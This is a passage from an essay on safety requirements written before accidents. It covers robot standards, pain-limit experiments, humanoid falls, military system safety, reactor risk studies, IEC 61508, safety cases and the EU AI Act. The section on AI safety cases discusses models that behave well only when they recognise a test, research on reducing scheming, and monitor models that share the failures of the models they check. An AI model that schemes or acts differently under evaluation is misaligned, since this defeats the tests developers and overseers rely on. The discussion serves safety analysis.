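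Williams may not have been the first under a broad definition either. The Associated Press's *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* reported in 1987 that robot accidents had killed ten Japanese workers over the previous nine years. If the first of those deaths came at the start of that period, it happened in about 1978, possibly before Williams died. It is therefore safer to call Williams the first person *known* to have died this way.

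### Draft requirements and near misses in Japan

In 1977, two years before Williams died, N. Sugimoto presented a paper on robot safety engineering and draft safety requirements at a symposium in Tokyo. The evidence at that time was mostly minor injuries and near misses. A survey by the Japanese robot manufacturers' association had found four injuries, including a pinched finger and a cut head, and 18 near misses.

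American investigators later appear to have mistaken these near misses for injuries. Sanderson and colleagues cite Sugimoto for 18 Japanese accidents "which resulted in injury", with unauthorised entry as an important factor. CDC attributes 11.2 per cent to unauthorised entry. Kawaguchi and colleagues list 18 near misses and attribute the same 11.2 per cent, or two cases, to people carelessly approaching the robot. Most of the others came from malfunctions of the robot or the equipment around it. The American reports therefore overstated how well the Japanese data supported the idea that workers' behaviour was the main problem.

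A draft existed, but in 1982 Kawaguchi and colleagues at the Japanese labour ministry's safety institute wrote that there were still no rules for using industrial robots safely, so each factory relied on its own judgement. Companies did not publish their accidents, which made it hard to learn from them.

The institute had too few accident reports for statistics. Its engineers knew of three serious accidents, in which robots had crushed people who thought the machines were idle. They added near misses and interviews from factories. They then divided the work around a robot into eight kinds of task, from installation to repair, and listed the ways each could hurt someone. Finally, they used *fault tree analysis*, the "FTA" in their title, to work backwards from each injury to the combinations of failures and mistakes that could cause it.

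The analysis identified hazards that the few known deaths alone would not have revealed. For example, programmers had to stand close to a robot while its power was on to teach it its movements. The machines were also unreliable. In a 1981 survey that the engineers cite, three quarters of the robots ran for less than 1,000 hours between failures, and more than a quarter ran for less than 100. At one car factory, robots moved unexpectedly a dozen or more times a year.

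Kawaguchi and colleagues also suggested that a robot could monitor the load on its arm and stop when it met unexpected resistance, before it crushed anyone. They said research on the human body would have to establish how much force was acceptable. Researchers did that work about three decades later.

### The first American standard

The Robotic Industries Association, a trade group, wrote the first American robot safety standard, R15.06. According to Franklin's *The Latest in Robot Safety Standards*, the group, now part of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), has worked on such standards since 1982. It had a confidential draft in 1984. ANSI published the 15-page standard as *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* on 13 June 1986.

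This work began two years before the death that NIOSH investigated, so that death cannot have started it. Urada's death may have influenced it. Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns* reported that Urada's death was well known enough for the International Labour Organization to cite in 1985, when it asked designers to build protection into robots. But the wording of the draft is better evidence of what the committee relied on than timing, which is weak evidence.

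Sanderson and colleagues quote two of its provisions. One was that the means of keeping people away should match the type and level of the hazard, a principle of hazard analysis that could apply to any machine. The other was that every robot capable of hazardous motion must have a slow speed. People could have thought of this without a death, because it followed from how they programmed robots. Fences with interlocked gates were not new, since Urada's plant already had one.

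The accidents contributed more to the details. After the 1984 death, NIOSH advised companies to enclose the whole work area instead of using rails, to stop installing safety poles, and to paint the robot's full range of movement on the floor so people could see where its back end might go. The designers of the Michigan plant could have foreseen all of this from a floor plan, but had not. On this evidence, the main ideas in R15.06 came from hazard analysis and existing ways of guarding machines, while accidents exposed mistakes in how companies applied them.

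The slow-speed rule had the same kind of gap as the French boiler ordinance of 1823, which required fusible plates before anyone knew at what temperatures they should melt. Sanderson and colleagues observe that nobody had yet determined by experiment what speed was slow enough to be safe. That speed depends on how quickly a person notices an unexpected movement and gets out of the way.

### What the standard achieved

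R15.06 is voluntary. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, lists it among standards that offer guidance but are not OSHA regulations. Franklin argues that such standards keep up with technology better than government rules, which can go decades without an update. The record of R15.06 only partly supports this. New editions appeared in 1992 and 1999, but the next two, in 2012 and 2025, took thirteen years each.

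Deaths continued, though it is unclear how many. A3's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* counts 27 in the United States from 1984 to 2013, while Hackaday gives at least 61 from 1992 to 2015. The second count is more than twice as high over a shorter period, so at least one must be incomplete or they must define a robot accident differently. Both are small beside the 4,585 workplace deaths of all kinds that A3 cites for 2013 alone, but few workers spend their day near a robot. To judge the R15.06 standard, we would need to know how many workers were near robots and which plants followed it. Without that information, a low total could reflect good fences or a small number of people at risk.

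### Measuring pain before the accidents

Designers of robots without fences could not rely on distance to protect people. These machines, often called *collaborative robots*, hand parts to people or share a workbench with them, so some collisions are likely. One way to make these collisions acceptable is *power and force limiting*, which keeps the robot too weak or too slow to hurt someone it bumps into, so designers have to know how much force hurts a person.

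Accident records could not supply this number. Conventional robots had crushed people, which showed that very large forces kill but not how much force causes pain. German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the body for the country's statutory accident insurers, therefore paid for experiments. The insurers expected fewer injuries and better working conditions. They also had a reason that recalls Urada's death, which is that if there is no fence, nobody is tempted to get round it (Behrens and Pliske, 2019, *Human-Robot Collaboration*).

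Researchers at the University of Mainz carried out the first large study, which DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes. They tested about 100 volunteers at 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf. A machine held the body part still and pressed a square plunger, 14 millimetres on each side with rounded edges, against the skin. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second. (Ten newtons is about the weight of a 1 kilogram bag of sugar.) The volunteer pressed a button when the pressure first became painful, and the machine recorded the force and how the pressure was distributed. The study produced about 9,000 usable measurements.

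The results went into ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It sets the limit for accidental contact at the onset of pain and does not permit even slight injuries. Because the same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area, the specification has a pressure limit, in newtons per square centimetre, for narrow or edged parts of a robot and a force limit, in newtons, for broad, blunt ones. It also distinguishes pinching, in which the robot traps a body part and keeps pressing, from a brief impact.

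The Mainz experiments covered only one of these combinations, slow pinching with a fairly narrow tool. According to Behrens and Pliske, most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional because the committee lacked a complete set of verified values when it published. The provisional limits came mostly from earlier literature, much of which covered few body parts or very few people. Experiments on corpses and animals were no substitute because they typically used forces large enough to kill.

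The specification was still an unusually clear example of an anticipatory requirement. Some of its limits were based directly on measurements from the experiments, before anyone had a record of injuries from the robots it covered.

### The second round of experiments

From 2015 to 2019, researchers at the Fraunhofer IFF, an institute in Magdeburg, worked with local physicians to fill the gaps. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body. They left out the neck muscle because the physicians feared that a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions. They began with the arms and legs and moved on to more vulnerable places only after confirming that pain began well before injury.

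They tested pinching with a hand-cranked version of the plunger, and impacts with a weighted pendulum that swung against the body a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before each blow. Nobody suffered even a slight injury.

The team then proposed a full set of limits. Some of those for blunt contact are:

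| Place on the body | Pinching limit (newtons) | Impact limit (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 60 | 90 |
| Abdomen | 60 | 90 |
| Breastbone | 80 | 110 |
| Forearm muscle | 100 | 170 |
| Thigh | 140 | 200 |
| Back of the hand | 150 | 250 |

A pinching limit restricts a robot's force directly. If an arm might trap someone's hand against a table, it has to stop pushing before its force reaches 150 newtons, about the weight of 15 kilograms.

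An impact limit restricts speed. Suppose that the chest behaves like a spring and does not move away from the blow. The moving arm has an energy of ½mv², where m is the mass that effectively takes part in the collision and v is its speed. The spring absorbs F²/2k, where F is the greatest force and k is the stiffness of the spring. Setting the two equal gives

v = F / √(km)

Take the limit of 110 newtons for the breastbone, an arm with an effective mass of 16.5 kilograms, and a chest that gives way by 1 millimetre for every 25 newtons, so that k is 25,000 newtons per metre. Then

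v = 110 / √(25,000 × 16.5) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

This is much slower than a person walks. With an effective mass of 6.5 kilograms, the same limit allows about 0.27 metres per second, so designers have a good reason to make arms light. The calculation shows why contact limits make robots slow, but an installer would still need to measure the force of a collision because real tissue is not a simple spring.

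### Are the limits too strict or too lax?

The Magdeburg researchers thought that pain might be too cautious a standard. Earlier experiments suggested that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force at which pain begins. If the rule prohibited bruises instead of pain, the arm in the example could move at about 0.5 metres per second and do far more work. A factory might reasonably prefer that rule, though workers might object because they would feel the blows.

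In another respect, the proposed limits are less strict than the phrase "no pain" suggests. The team set them at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, in line with the existing pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, so about three quarters of people would feel slight pain at the limit. The figures also assume a workforce that is 70 per cent male, and women's thresholds were lower in much of the body. The team's statistical model implies that a blow of 110 newtons to the breastbone would be at least slightly painful for roughly nine in ten women and six in ten men, though nobody would expect it to cause an injury.

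A more serious doubt about the Mainz figures arose when the Magdeburg team repeated that procedure with 11 volunteers and got much lower pressures. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz values were on average almost three times as high. For the abdomen, Mainz reported 335 newtons per square centimetre and Magdeburg 49. The 335 is also hard to reconcile with the force of 36 newtons that the Mainz team reported for the same place. Spread evenly over the plunger's face of just under 2 square centimetres, that force gives about 18 newtons per square centimetre. Pressure under a plunger is higher in some spots than others, but soft tissue tends to even out the difference.

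Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but another experiment, on 90 men, used the same kind of plunger and its results were much closer to those from Magdeburg. Some of the Mainz values, which were supposed to be the best-supported limits in ISO/TS 15066, may be too high. Careful measurement before an accident is better than a guess, but someone still needs to repeat it.

### From a technical specification to the main standard

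ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its first part, for robot makers, took its modern form in 2006, and its second, for the companies that install robots, in 2011. The 2025 edition brought the contact rules into the main standard. The second part grew from 72 pages to 223, according to ANSI. The American version, R15.06, had 15 pages in its first edition and now has 403, including a third part for users.

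The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An arm that meets the contact limits for a person's hand when fitted with a padded gripper may exceed them when carrying a sheet of metal with a sharp edge. The limits therefore apply to the whole task, including the tool, the workpiece and anything a person could be trapped against. This makes the assessment more realistic but leaves more of the work to the installer, who may have less expertise than the manufacturer. Sanderson and colleagues raised the same concern in 1986 about small companies that bought used robots and installed them in existing workshops.

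No one can yet tell from injury data whether the contact limits work. The two American counts of robot deaths end in 2013 and 2015, before ISO/TS 15066 appeared, and they do not separate collaborative robots from the rest. The specification is meant to prevent bruises and pain, so death counts would be a poor test of it, and workers may not report such minor injuries. A useful study would record collisions and minor injuries per hour of work shared with robots, and compare workplaces that measured contact forces with those that did not. The insurers who paid for the pain experiments are well placed to collect this data because they also handle the claims.

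### Robots that can fall over

A humanoid robot can fall on someone, and fences, emergency stops and contact limits do not deal with that hazard well. Cutting the power to a factory arm usually makes it safer, but a robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance and may fall if it loses power. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that current models average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. If the centre of gravity of such a robot is 80 centimetres up, a fall releases about 520 joules, compared with about a quarter of a joule in the earlier example of a collision with the breastbone. A person under the robot would absorb only part of that energy, but contact limits for a slow arm clearly do not cover this case.

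Prather and Keller were writing for a study group of IEEE, an engineering society. The group concluded that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable by itself. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the research concerned physical safety, including how to avoid collisions and handle falls, so a standards committee could build on it.

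ISO is writing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. The component maker Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives it three years, which would put publication in mid-2028. The work was slightly further along than that start date suggests, because ISO already had a working draft at the comment stage in June 2025 (ISO, 2025). By June 2026, ISO had opened a consultation on the next stage, a committee draft. The standard still needed a wider vote among ISO's members and final approval.

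The draft has a European counterpart, which could give it more force than R15.06 has had. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), a record from the Serbian standards body, links a project to adopt it with the European Union's Machinery Regulation. If the EU formally recognises the result as a *harmonised standard*, a robot that follows it will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Manufacturers could still choose not to follow it, but they would then have to prove compliance in some other way.

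Prather and Keller found that manufacturers were already running trials of humanoids in factories, logistics centres and healthcare facilities in 2025. In China, the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies aim to have the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry has also proposed at least 100 standards, but these are not due until 2028. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028. The industry tends to promise a lot, but even if this forecast is off by a few months, the first such robots will probably arrive before the ISO standard or at about the same time.

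The standard could still come before *wide* use. Ten thousand humanoids would be few compared with the more than 4.2 million industrial robots that ANSI reports worldwide in 2023, and manufacturers could change their designs more easily now than after selling a million of them. ISO's committee also doesn't need a death to know that a two-legged robot can fall, but it lacks an agreed test of how reliably a robot keeps its balance, and of how it should come down if it cannot. Prather and Keller consider such tests most urgent for stability. Novanta adds that the group wants to specify safe outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers, which avoids locking a young technology into particular designs but makes good tests even more important.

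The draft covers far fewer uses than are planned for humanoids. It applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out remote-controlled robots. A second part, on installing the robots for particular tasks, is to follow. For homes, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. But the people most at risk from a falling robot include small children and the elderly, who would encounter it at home, without the training that a factory can require.

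## Requirements derived from hazard analysis instead of accidents

Researchers could measure pain for the robot standard by experimenting on people because a light collision does little harm, but nobody can study an accidental missile launch or a reactor meltdown that way. Starting in the 1960s, engineers working on missiles and reactors learned to derive safety requirements by analyzing what could go wrong. Their methods are probably the most thorough attempt to specify requirements before accidents happen, and some AI researchers now want to use them.

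### Why missile engineers could not "fly, fix, fly"

Before the 1940s, aircraft designers dealt with the obvious hazards, flew the aircraft until something failed, and corrected it. Engineers came to call this "fly-fix-fly". With this approach, the US Air Force still had more than 10 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s and lost about $100 million a year, according to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000). An air force can survive such losses, but nuclear weapons and space travel needed systems that were "first-time safe", according to the textbook chapter *The History of System Safety*.

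The idea of designing safety in from the start was older than the missiles. In 1946 the engineer William Stieglitz argued that aircraft makers needed a safety group as much as an aerodynamics group. He also accepted that nobody could prove a particular design feature had prevented an accident.

The Air Force's missile division published the first safety specification for a whole weapon system in 1962. (The handbook also gives 1960, but the document's number, 62-41, fits the later date.) Contractors had to analyse and classify hazards from the first design onwards. That autumn the director of the Minuteman missile programme made this work a contract deliverable. In July 1969 the Department of Defense extended the approach to all the armed services in the standard MIL-STD-882.

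Past accidents still mattered in this discipline, which the military calls *system safety*. The Air Force Safety Agency describes it as a way of applying the lessons of accident investigations to new designs. But engineers now had to deal with a hazard before the system entered service, even if that hazard had never hurt anyone.

### From a list of hazards to a requirement

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the fifth revision of MIL-STD-882, sets out the method in eight steps. The department amended it in 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. In one of the Air Force Safety Agency's examples, a safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that if a radar circuit lost voltage, it would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude without warning the pilot.

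Engineers begin by checking the hardware, the software, the people involved and the conditions of use for hazards. They enter each hazard in a log that both the contractor and the government can see.

Engineers then estimate how bad the resulting accident could be and how likely it is. The worst of the four severity categories, "catastrophic", covers any accident that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. Likelihood runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. If there are no data, they may use verbal definitions instead. "Remote", for example, means unlikely but possible during the life of the item.

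A table turns the two estimates into a level of risk. A catastrophic accident with a remote likelihood is a "serious" risk, and an improbable one is still a "medium" risk. Before the system can expose anyone to the hazard, an official with the right authority must accept the risk that remains. If that risk is serious or high, a representative of the system's users must agree before the official accepts it.

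Engineers have to choose safeguards in a fixed order. Ideally they remove the hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they make the accident less likely or less severe, then add protective devices, then warnings. Signs, procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on these alone against a catastrophic hazard. For example, the Michigan plant where a robot killed a man in 1984 had relied heavily on training to keep him out of a gap it could have fenced.

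Finally, engineers must show by analysis, testing or inspection that the safeguards work, and keep the log up to date for as long as the system is in use. In the PAVE LOW case, the Air Force quickly banned certain low-level missions for the helicopter and two other aircraft types with the same radar system, until it had corrected the fault.

That is a clear example of a requirement that came before the accident. How much the whole programme achieved is harder to say. The Navy's F-14, whose airframe had a formal system safety programme, had 5.77 material-failure accidents per 100,000 hours. The older F-4, which had no such programme, had 9.52. The Air Force Safety Agency itself says this comparison proves nothing, because the aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions. The agency's individual cases are better evidence because readers can trace each fix to a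 particular hazard, although the agency chose successes.

The severity scale's top category starts at a single death, so an accident that could kill one pilot ranks with one that could kill a million people. The scale would not help anyone decide which AI catastrophe to worry about most, though it may be adequate for an aircraft programme.

### What the reactor study foresaw

Reactor engineers wanted a number for the likelihood of a disaster. In 1957, as Congress prepared the Price-Anderson Act, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure.

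*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how attempts to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident gave very different answers. One contractor, with little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate ran from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ per year, or at most about one accident in 100 million years of operation. General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance were less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called this "nonsense", and other experts put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

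In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to do better. Bell Labs had developed fault trees for the missile programme ten years earlier, and Rasmussen's team combined them with *event trees*. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safeguard then works. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling fails in one such case in 100, that path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. Adding up all the paths gives the total risk, provided nobody has left out an important one.

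The AEC expected the study to confirm the figure of one in a million. The August 1974 draft put it at one in 17,000, almost 60 times as high, which would mean an accident about every 17 years with 1,000 reactors. But the draft also found that the consequences would be milder than earlier studies had predicted.

The sources of the risk were as surprising as its size. Safety rules concentrated on a set of severe "design basis" accidents. But in the final report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, much of the danger came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several safeguards at once. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had by then taken over regulation from the AEC.)

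On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, though it had not forecast an accident at this plant.

### Why the warning did not become a rule in time

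Critics had attacked the study's numbers as soon as it appeared. In 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the agency's website. It also objected that the executive summary's "soothing tones" did not reflect how uncertain the estimates were. The summary had compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with reactor risks that Rasmussen's team could estimate only roughly. In early 1979 the NRC disowned the summary and told its staff to use such methods with caution. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff".

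Three Mile Island happened two months later. Two things seem to explain the missed warning better than the critics do. AEC leaders had wanted the study largely to persuade the public that reactors were safe, and the summary presented it that way. The study also listed the largest risks without turning them into requirements, so someone still had to decide what the findings meant for valves, alarms and operator training, and then make plant owners comply. The critics seem less to blame because the draft had been available for more than four years by then, and two months would hardly have been enough to retrain operators across the country.

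After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the NRC drew on the study's findings in its regulations. As with the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments, much of the content of the rules came from the analysis, and an accident prompted their adoption. Both accounts of the study come from Wellock, the NRC's historian, and the agency benefits if its study appears vindicated. Still, the dates show that the study's warning preceded the accident. The wider record of nuclear regulation is less encouraging, since *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) traces many of its current approaches to the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

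### Integrity levels and 3,400 years of testing

Until the 1980s, the systems that shut down dangerous factory processes mostly used electrical relays, whose behaviour engineers could follow and check. When computers arrived, many people doubted that they could trust software with this job, because a fault might stay hidden for years until some rare condition triggered it. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for such systems, IEC 61508, in 1998. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) traces the standard to these doubts and mentions no particular accident.

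*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on active electronic systems. Lundteigen uses a washing machine as an example. The rotating drum is a hazard, and the hazardous event is somebody opening the door while it turns. A lock that holds the door shut would be a safety function. Engineers work out how much the function must reduce the risk and assign it one of four *safety integrity levels*. For functions that work continuously or are needed at least once a year, each level sets a range for the rate of dangerous failures. The last two columns of the table below come from a calculation explained after it.

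| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to show by testing alone that a system meets level 3, so its failure rate must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence, the test must last so long that a system with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it without a failure:

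e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/λ = 3.0/10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁷ hours

A year has 8,766 hours, so the test takes about 3,400 years. A single failure would raise this to about 5,400 years. A manufacturer could test 1,000 copies at once and finish in under three and a half years, but only if the design stayed the same throughout and the test conditions matched those of real use.

The same arithmetic applies to the AEC staff's informal goal of 10⁻⁷ a year for any one type of major reactor accident. Confirming it would take 30 million accident-free reactor-years, or 30,000 years with 1,000 reactors, and Wellock calls such goals "unverifiable".

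### Redundancy and evidence about the design

Engineers avoid the testing problem partly by combining components they can test. Showing that a shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed would take about 30,000 successful trials of the whole system. But if two separate valves can each do the job, and each fails once in 100 times, both should fail only once in 10,000. Confirming a failure rate of one in 100 takes about 300 trials per valve.

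This works only if the valves fail independently. If 5 per cent of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both, the pair fails about 6 times in 10,000, or six times as often as the simple calculation suggests. At a reactor in West Germany, for example, a manufacturing defect disabled the relays that were supposed to trigger an emergency shutdown. Software is especially prone to this problem because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

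The integrity levels therefore also determine how carefully engineers must work. At levels 3 and 4, for example, IEC 61508 strongly recommends computer-aided checks of error-prone code. An outside company usually certifies the product. Once the product is in use, the plant's owner records failures, recalculates the failure rate, and tests the equipment more often if the rate is too high. These steps give engineers reasons to believe they have found most of the faults, and a chance to correct the estimate later, but do not prove that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷.

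The Department of Defense is more sceptical of failure probabilities for software. According to its standard, the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". The department instead assesses how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has. It applies the strictest treatment to programs that can act without any possibility of outside intervention.

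### Safety cases and the Piper Alpha disaster

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator writes it, and a regulator can challenge it. The state sets a goal and the operator must argue that its own design achieves it, whereas under the French boiler rules the state specified the valves and the thickness of the plates. British operators must usually reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", so they can stop only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

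Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. The public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore oil industry, and regulations made them compulsory there in 1992. The method was already more than twenty years old when the disaster happened, so the government could have learned how it worked without the accident.

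An operator that has already decided to go ahead can build a safety case from only the evidence that supports the decision, which safety engineers call "paper safety". To avoid this, engineers should start the safety case when they start the design, so that they can still change what they build if they find a gap in the argument.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues find that much of the research on AI safety cases has adopted the name but not enough of the method. It focuses mostly on whether a finished model is safe to release, and the typical argument is that tests found no dangerous behaviour. They point out that aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because the test aircraft didn't crash.

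Their alternative begins with the claim that a frontier AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. They divide this into claims about hazardous events, such as a model helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or a model only appearing to share its developers' aims. For each event, the developer must give arguments and evidence from development, release and later use.

They also sketch how a developer might reduce the weapons risk step by step. The training data contains too much text for the developer to remove every dangerous fact. But the developer can train the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that the model learns to refuse dangerous requests, and then train it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone at the company must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Training on ratings can also make a model more likely to flatter its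 users. Like the safety pole in the Michigan factory, this safeguard creates a new hazard, which should also go on the list.

Feakins and colleagues work in safety assurance and so have some stake in its methods, but they concede that many of the field's quantitative techniques may not suit AI. Their example shows how to organise an argument, but not that anyone has strong enough evidence to complete it.

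### Where the methods break down for AI

Of the steps in hazard analysis, listing hazards carries over best to AI. People can recognise that a model might help with a cyberattack before any catastrophe occurs. It is harder to know when the list is complete and to agree on what belongs in it. Completeness was also one of Hanauer's worries about reactors. One influential proposal for AI safety cases counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when it reaches that threshold.

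The Department of Defense's method of classifying software could also be useful because it does not require a failure rate. Under this method, an AI agent that can spend money or run equipment without approval would need stricter checks than one that drafts messages for a person to send.

Learned systems fit IEC 61508 much less well. Lundteigen says the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. Engineers specify a conventional program explicitly and can review its code, but a learned system's specification lies partly in its training data, and nobody can read the finished model the same way. Its performance may also get worse over time. In 2024 the international standards bodies published a report on ways to use AI in safety functions, and they are now developing it into a formal standard.

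In the meantime, engineers can keep AI out of the safety function. For example, a learned program may steer a robot arm while a simple, separate device enforces the contact limits. This works well when the danger is a force, temperature or pressure that such a device can measure, but no simple device can detect whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. A developer can use a second AI model to check the first model's answers, but the two may well fail on the same requests, especially if they were trained on similar data. The developer therefore cannot simply multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

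Developers can run large numbers of tests more easily on an AI model than on a machine, but the results hold only for the version tested and for requests like those in the test. By the formula that gave 3,400 years, 3 million test requests without a failure are enough for 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests, and a developer can run that many automatically. However, people find new uses for a model, attackers search for requests that make it fail, and after each update the developer would strictly have to start counting again.

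Unlike a boiler or a relay, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it would do something dangerous in one of every 10,000 real tasks. A test of 3 million tasks should reveal about 300 cases, but if the model recognises the test every time and behaves well, the developer will see none. Running more tests of the same kind won't help.

This is already a practical difficulty. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, trained models to reason about rules against *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The rate of scheming in tests fell from more than 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The researchers also found that models behaved better when they recognised they were being tested, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use. However, the researchers had designed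 the tests to provoke scheming, which should be rarer in ordinary tasks.

These gaps are serious for uses that demand great certainty. Verma and Williams found only a few attempts to write safety cases for AI in high-hazard industries, and the two they cite concern hypothetical systems. They expect that the level of certainty nuclear plants require will be difficult to reach with the traditional method.

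Feakins and colleagues find that frontier AI has no equivalent of ISO 26262, the international standard from which car makers can take integrity levels and derive detailed requirements. Frontier AI companies set their own danger levels under voluntary commitments. A regulator could check whether a company's argument supports its conclusion, but would have no agreed standard for judging whether the conclusion was strict enough.

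## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

The European Union (EU) adopted the AI Act in 2024, before experts had written the technical standards that were supposed to explain how to comply with it. By late 2026, they had finished the standard for one subject out of ten, and the EU had postponed the duties that depended on the standards. Legislators wrote the Act mostly in anticipation of harm, not in response to a single disaster, so it is a good test of what happens when they adopt requirements first and leave others to specify them.

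### From a machine guard to an AI system

The EU has used a single method to regulate many products since 1985. Legislators write *essential requirements*, which set a goal without much technical detail, and committees of experts write harmonised standards on how to reach it. As with the robot standards, following the harmonised standards is voluntary, but a product that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements.

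The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, illustrates the method. It requires manufacturers to design moving parts so that nobody can be hurt by touching them, or else to fit guards or protective devices. A separate standard, EN ISO 13857, gives the minimum distance between a guard and a blade, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. If a mesh guard has square openings 12 to 30 mm wide, a hand can get through, and the mesh must be at least 120 mm from the danger. If the openings are 40 to 120 mm wide, a whole arm can get through, and the minimum distance rises to 850 mm.

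The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems that influence decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, called the provider, must manage risks, check the training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

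This last phrase corresponds to the rule on moving parts, but nobody has written the equivalent of the table of distances. The gap matters more because providers assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product. Without a standard, a provider has to decide what "appropriate" means and then judge whether its own system meets that definition.

### The missed deadlines and the amendment of 2026

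EU officials saw early that they would need standards. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (December 2022) came a year and a half before the Act became law. In May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects by April 2025.

The standards bodies missed that date and expected to finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission renewed its request in June 2025, but accounts of the new deadline differ. A timeline from the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025), gives August 2025, while a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible, since a two-month extension would have achieved little. Nine of the ten subjects had no finished standard on either date.

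CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the standards bodies took in October 2025. Small groups of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the end of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) adds that a draft could skip the final vote if the vote after public consultation was favourable. These measures saved time but gave less opportunity to take part to unions, consumer groups and others who had not been involved from the start.

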